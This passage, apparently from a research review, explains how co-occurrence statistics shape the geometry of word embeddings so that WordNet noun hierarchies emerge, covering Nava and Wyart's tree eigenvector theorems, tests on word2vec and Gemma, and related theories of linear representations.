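There is also a gap in the theory. The formula covers a word's input vector and a neighbour's output vector, whereas tests of categories compare the input vectors of two words. Levy and Goldberg knew of no proof that training gives similar words large inner products with each other. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, narrow the gap with a simplified word2vec whose training they can solve exactly, and which performs much like the original. In the form that Nava and Wyart use, each word has a single vector, and the inner product of words $i$ and $j$ approximates

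$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

This is close to the PMI when two words occur together about as often as they would by chance, but it always lies between $-2$ and 2. For "eagle" and "nest" it is 1.81.

A vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has dimensions, so the vectors can keep only the strongest axes of this matrix. An axis, or eigenvector, assigns one number to each word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. If the axis has length 1, a word's coordinate on it is the word's number times the square root of the eigenvalue. The exact solution of Karkada, Simon and colleagues shows that the vectors acquire these axes one at a time during training.

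### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

If words that are close in WordNet also occur together more often, this matrix will contain the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart checked this on the English Wikipedia. They kept only words that WordNet lists as nouns and counted pairs up to 16 words apart in what was left, with more weight for nearer pairs. They then averaged $M$ over sampled pairs at each distance from zero to six links. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the fitted curve is

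$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

where $d$ is the number of links. Each extra link reduces the value to about 29 per cent of what it was. By this curve, two directly linked words occur together about 80 per cent more often than chance predicts, words two links apart about 18 per cent more often, and words three links apart about 5 per cent.

$M$ still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose lowest common hypernym was at the same depth. So the decline is not just a side effect of words a short distance apart tending to share a more specific hypernym.

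The theory assumes this decline without explaining it. A likely reason is that texts on one topic mention related kinds of thing. For example, an article on birds of prey will name eagles, hawks and falcons. Because many words are deleted, a 16-word window can reach well beyond one sentence, so it mostly captures topic.

### The main axes of a regular tree

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about hierarchies that are perfect binary trees, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two direct hyponyms. They assume that the inner product of two words depends only on the distance between them.

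By the first theorem, one can choose the axes so that some give the same number to all words on a level and each of the others belongs to a single branching point, such as "animal". The axis for "animal" gives opposite numbers to the two branches below it and zero to every other word. This is because swapping the two branches leaves all distances unchanged, so their contributions cancel for any word elsewhere in the tree.

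The second theorem orders the axes by eigenvalue, provided that the inner products are positive and fall with distance. All words have the same sign on the axis with the largest eigenvalue. Among the remaining axes, the largest eigenvalue for a branching point high in the tree is at least as large as that for any branching point lower down, so broad branches separate before fine ones.

A tree of seven words is small enough to work through. "Organism" has the hyponyms "plant" and "animal". Below "plant" are "flower" and "tree", and below "animal" are "bird" and "fish". Let the inner product of two words be $2^{-d}$, so it is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for "bird" and "animal", 0.25 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.0625 for "bird" and "flower". The four strongest axes, scaled so that the largest number on each is 1, are:

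| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

We can check the second row by multiplying each word's number on that axis by its inner product with "flower" and adding the results. The plant branch contributes $1 + 0.25 + 0.5$ and the animal branch $-0.125 - 0.0625 - 0.0625$, for a total of 1.5. The number for "flower" is 1, so the total matches the axis's eigenvalue of 1.5. The other three eigenvalues are 0.66, 0.375 and 0.32, and their axes mainly distinguish words by level.

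The example also shows how a limited number of dimensions can sharpen categories. With all seven axes, the cosine is 0.25 for "flower" and "tree" and 0.06 for "flower" and "bird". If the embedding keeps only the two strongest axes, the cosines become 1 and 0.01. This separates plants from animals, but it also gives "flower" and "tree" the same vector.

The exponential decay also makes two direct hyponyms partially orthogonal given their category word. In the full seven dimensions, each word's Markov boundary is the set of words directly linked to it. But this depends on the exact form of the decay. Nava and Wyart also fitted a power law, $f(d) = 1.967\,(1+d)^{-2.153}$, which would give two such hyponyms a cosine of 0.094. Removing the category word's component would leave 0.046, about half.

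### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory on real vectors, Nava and Wyart sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each word at the top. They compared the strongest axes predicted by the fitted curve with those of the words' actual vectors. Comparing axes one by one would not work, because axes with equal eigenvalues can mix freely. In the seven-word example, any combination of the flower-tree and bird-fish axes is as good as the original two. They therefore compared the spaces that the top $k$ axes span:

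$$g(k) = \frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the top $k$ measured and predicted axes, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of axes span the same space and averages $k/15$ if one set is random.

For both word2vec and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors, the alignment was well above that of a control that shuffled vectors among all the words. This held for the trees under "organism", "cognition" and the other top words with enough hyponyms. It also held for Gemma with centred but unwhitened vectors, and for both models when the power law replaced the exponential.

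A stricter control kept the same 15 vectors in each tree but shuffled their positions. It was needed because any group of similar vectors has a strongest axis on which they all share a sign, whatever their order. The real alignment was higher than in this control too, so it depends partly on how the vectors are arranged within each tree.

The word2vec result is less independent than it sounds, because Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from the matrix $M$ instead of training word2vec, and they had fitted the curve to the same matrix. The test therefore shows that individual trees follow the average decline, but not that trained word2vec vectors do. Gemma's vectors came from a separate training process on other text, so their agreement with the theory is better evidence.

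The sample is also narrow, because only 21 words in the hierarchy have enough hyponyms to head a 15-word tree, and the thousands of trees under each one reuse many of the same words. With seven-word trees, 144 words qualified, and the alignment exceeded the stricter control for most of them.

The theory matched the vectors inside the models much less closely than those at the output end. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model single words such as "Animal" and took the vectors from the middle layer. They did not tune the layer or the prompt, so a better choice might improve the match.

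Three simplifications limit the theory further:

- **Senses:** The tests use 11,735 words, each matched to one WordNet sense. Words such as "bat" are largely left out, though a language model must handle them.
- **Shape:** The theorems extend to trees with more than two branches at each point, but every point on a level must have the same number. WordNet is far less regular, and the exact symmetry then fails.
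- **Noise:** The theory replaces the co-occurrence of each pair with the average for its distance. Small deviations do little harm to axes whose eigenvalues are far apart, but they mix axes with similar ones. In the seven-word tree, the splits at the bottom (0.75) are close to the strongest axis that separates levels (0.66), so modest noise could blend them.

### Statistics or function?

Park and colleagues derived the hierarchy's right angles from the idea that adding the vector for "animal" should make animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Nava and Wyart looked for the same right angles in vectors that have no such function. They built these word vectors from the fitted curve and WordNet distances, without a language model, and estimated concept vectors from independent samples of words. The differences between child and parent vectors were nearly at right angles to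 the parent vectors, as in Gemma.

In the seven-word tree, the concept vector for animals is the mean of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and the one for organisms is the mean of all seven word vectors. The difference between these two concept vectors has a cosine of $-0.03$ with the organism vector, which is within two degrees of a right angle. However, complete word lists like these make a near-right angle more likely even for unrelated vectors. The angle is much further from a right angle for single words, where the difference between "bird" and "animal" has a cosine of $-0.5$ with "animal".

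So the right angles are not evidence that a model arranges its vectors to control categories separately. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The evidence does not support that conclusion for Gemma, because Gemma learned by predicting the next token, not by compressing a table of pairs, and two processes can produce similar geometry for different reasons.

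The two explanations also overlap. A model that predicts text well must reproduce how often words occur together, so part of its function is to match these statistics. Separating the explanations would require changing how often words occur together in the training text and checking whether the geometry of the embeddings changes too.

### Structure that survives missing pairs

Researchers have done something like this for word embeddings, though not for hierarchies. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. Their explanation resembles that of Nava and Wyart, except that co-occurrence depends on the time between two months instead of the distance in a hierarchy. When they deleted all co-occurrences between months from the matrix and computed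 vectors of 1,000 numbers for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.)

The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

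If hierarchies work the same way, "eagle" and "hawk" could have similar vectors without ever occurring together, as long as they shared other neighbours. This would also answer the objection to the theory that two members of a category may rarely appear in the same passage. But nobody appears to have deleted the co-occurrences within a WordNet category and repeated the tests.

Word analogies are similarly robust. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by a factor that depends on whether they share it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute adds a separate term to the PMI. In this model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly. The model also explains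 an earlier finding that analogies persist when the relevant pairs, such as "king" and "queen", are removed from the text.

Independent attributes don't form a hierarchy, however, because they can occur in any combination, whereas only an animal can be a mammal. Hierarchy therefore required a separate theory.

### Explanations from next-token prediction

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (2025), Zhao and Thrampoulidis study the training that language models receive. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which records only whether the word ever follows the context. Their analysis shows that the unembedding vectors come to reflect the main axes of the centred table.

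They illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", where the attribute might be "grows roots" and the subject "tulip". The strongest axis separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals such as "dog" from other animals such as "trout". Stronger axes also develop faster, so a model would learn the broad distinction first.

This agrees with the order that Nava and Wyart predict, but the source of the structure is different. "Dog" and "cat" are close because they follow the same contexts, even if they never appear in the same sentence. The analysis is greatly simplified, since it treats the vector for each context as a free parameter and assumes at least as many dimensions as words, which no large language model has. The result about speed also relies on a squared-error loss, not the usual loss.

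Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give more weight to the training method than to the text. (Three of them also proposed the partial orthogonality test.) In their model, contexts and tokens both express hidden yes-or-no concepts. Some pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ in only one concept. When the context determines that concept, the wrong token should have a probability near zero. Training keeps lowering that probability by lengthening the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

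Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step, settles on the direction that separates the contexts by the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every pair, so this direction is too, and the differences within pairs become parallel whatever the other concepts are. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss with the context vectors held fixed. In their simulations, parallel differences appeared even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random.

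This account can explain why a concept has a single direction without relying on particular co-occurrence statistics. It explains categories less well, because the full results assume that every combination of concepts exists, including a mammal that is a plant. It also doesn't explain why broad categories separate before narrow ones. The two accounts are best seen as complementary, with the optimiser favouring straight directions and the text determining which categories lie close together.

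In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) argue that language models have much in common that co-occurrence does not explain. They placed about 300 words in the same prompts and measured how similarly models from six families arranged them. The models' arrangements matched one another much better than they matched those of word2vec or GloVe, and scrambling the prompts weakened the match between models.

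Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the shared geometry can't be reduced to co-occurrence fits the weak results Nava and Wyart found in the middle layers. However, word2vec and GloVe also differ from language models in their training text and number of dimensions, which could account for some of the gap. Hu and colleagues didn't test WordNet categories either.

### What co-occurrence cannot supply

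Even a perfect match with WordNet distance would not show which word of a pair is more general. The matrix $M$ is symmetric, and distances alone don't determine which word is at the top of a hierarchy. For example, if we make "flower" the root of the seven-word tree, "plant" is below "flower", and "organism" and "tree" are below "plant". A plant is then a kind of flower, but all the distances, and therefore all the vectors, are the same as before.

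Other clues can show which word is at the top of a regular tree. "Organism" is the only word with exactly two links, and the axis with eigenvalue 0.66 ranks the words by level, with values of 1 for "organism", 0.12 for "plant" and "animal", and $-0.46$ for the four words at the bottom. But this axis is weaker than the splits at the bottom, so a small embedding may drop it. It also doesn't help with a chain such as "animal", "bird" and "canary", which has the same distances in either order.

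The formula for $M$ also divides out word frequency, which was a fairly good guide to the hypernym in HyperLex.

Words that share a topic but not a category are another problem. "Coffee" and "mug" probably have a high PMI, and nothing in the matrix shows that they belong to different categories. The theory avoids this problem by averaging over all pairs at a given distance, which hides the thematic pairs among many unrelated ones.

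Word order could indicate which of two words is more general, which pair counts don't. People write "eagles and other birds" but not "birds and other eagles". Word2vec ignores order within its window, so it would get the same pairs from both phrases, whereas a language model can learn the difference. This may help explain why Cao and colleagues' probe recognised the direction of hypernymy better on LLaMA than on fastText. But the probe did slightly worse on LLaDA, also a language model, than on fastText, so access to word order doesn't guarantee that a word's vector will encode this direction.
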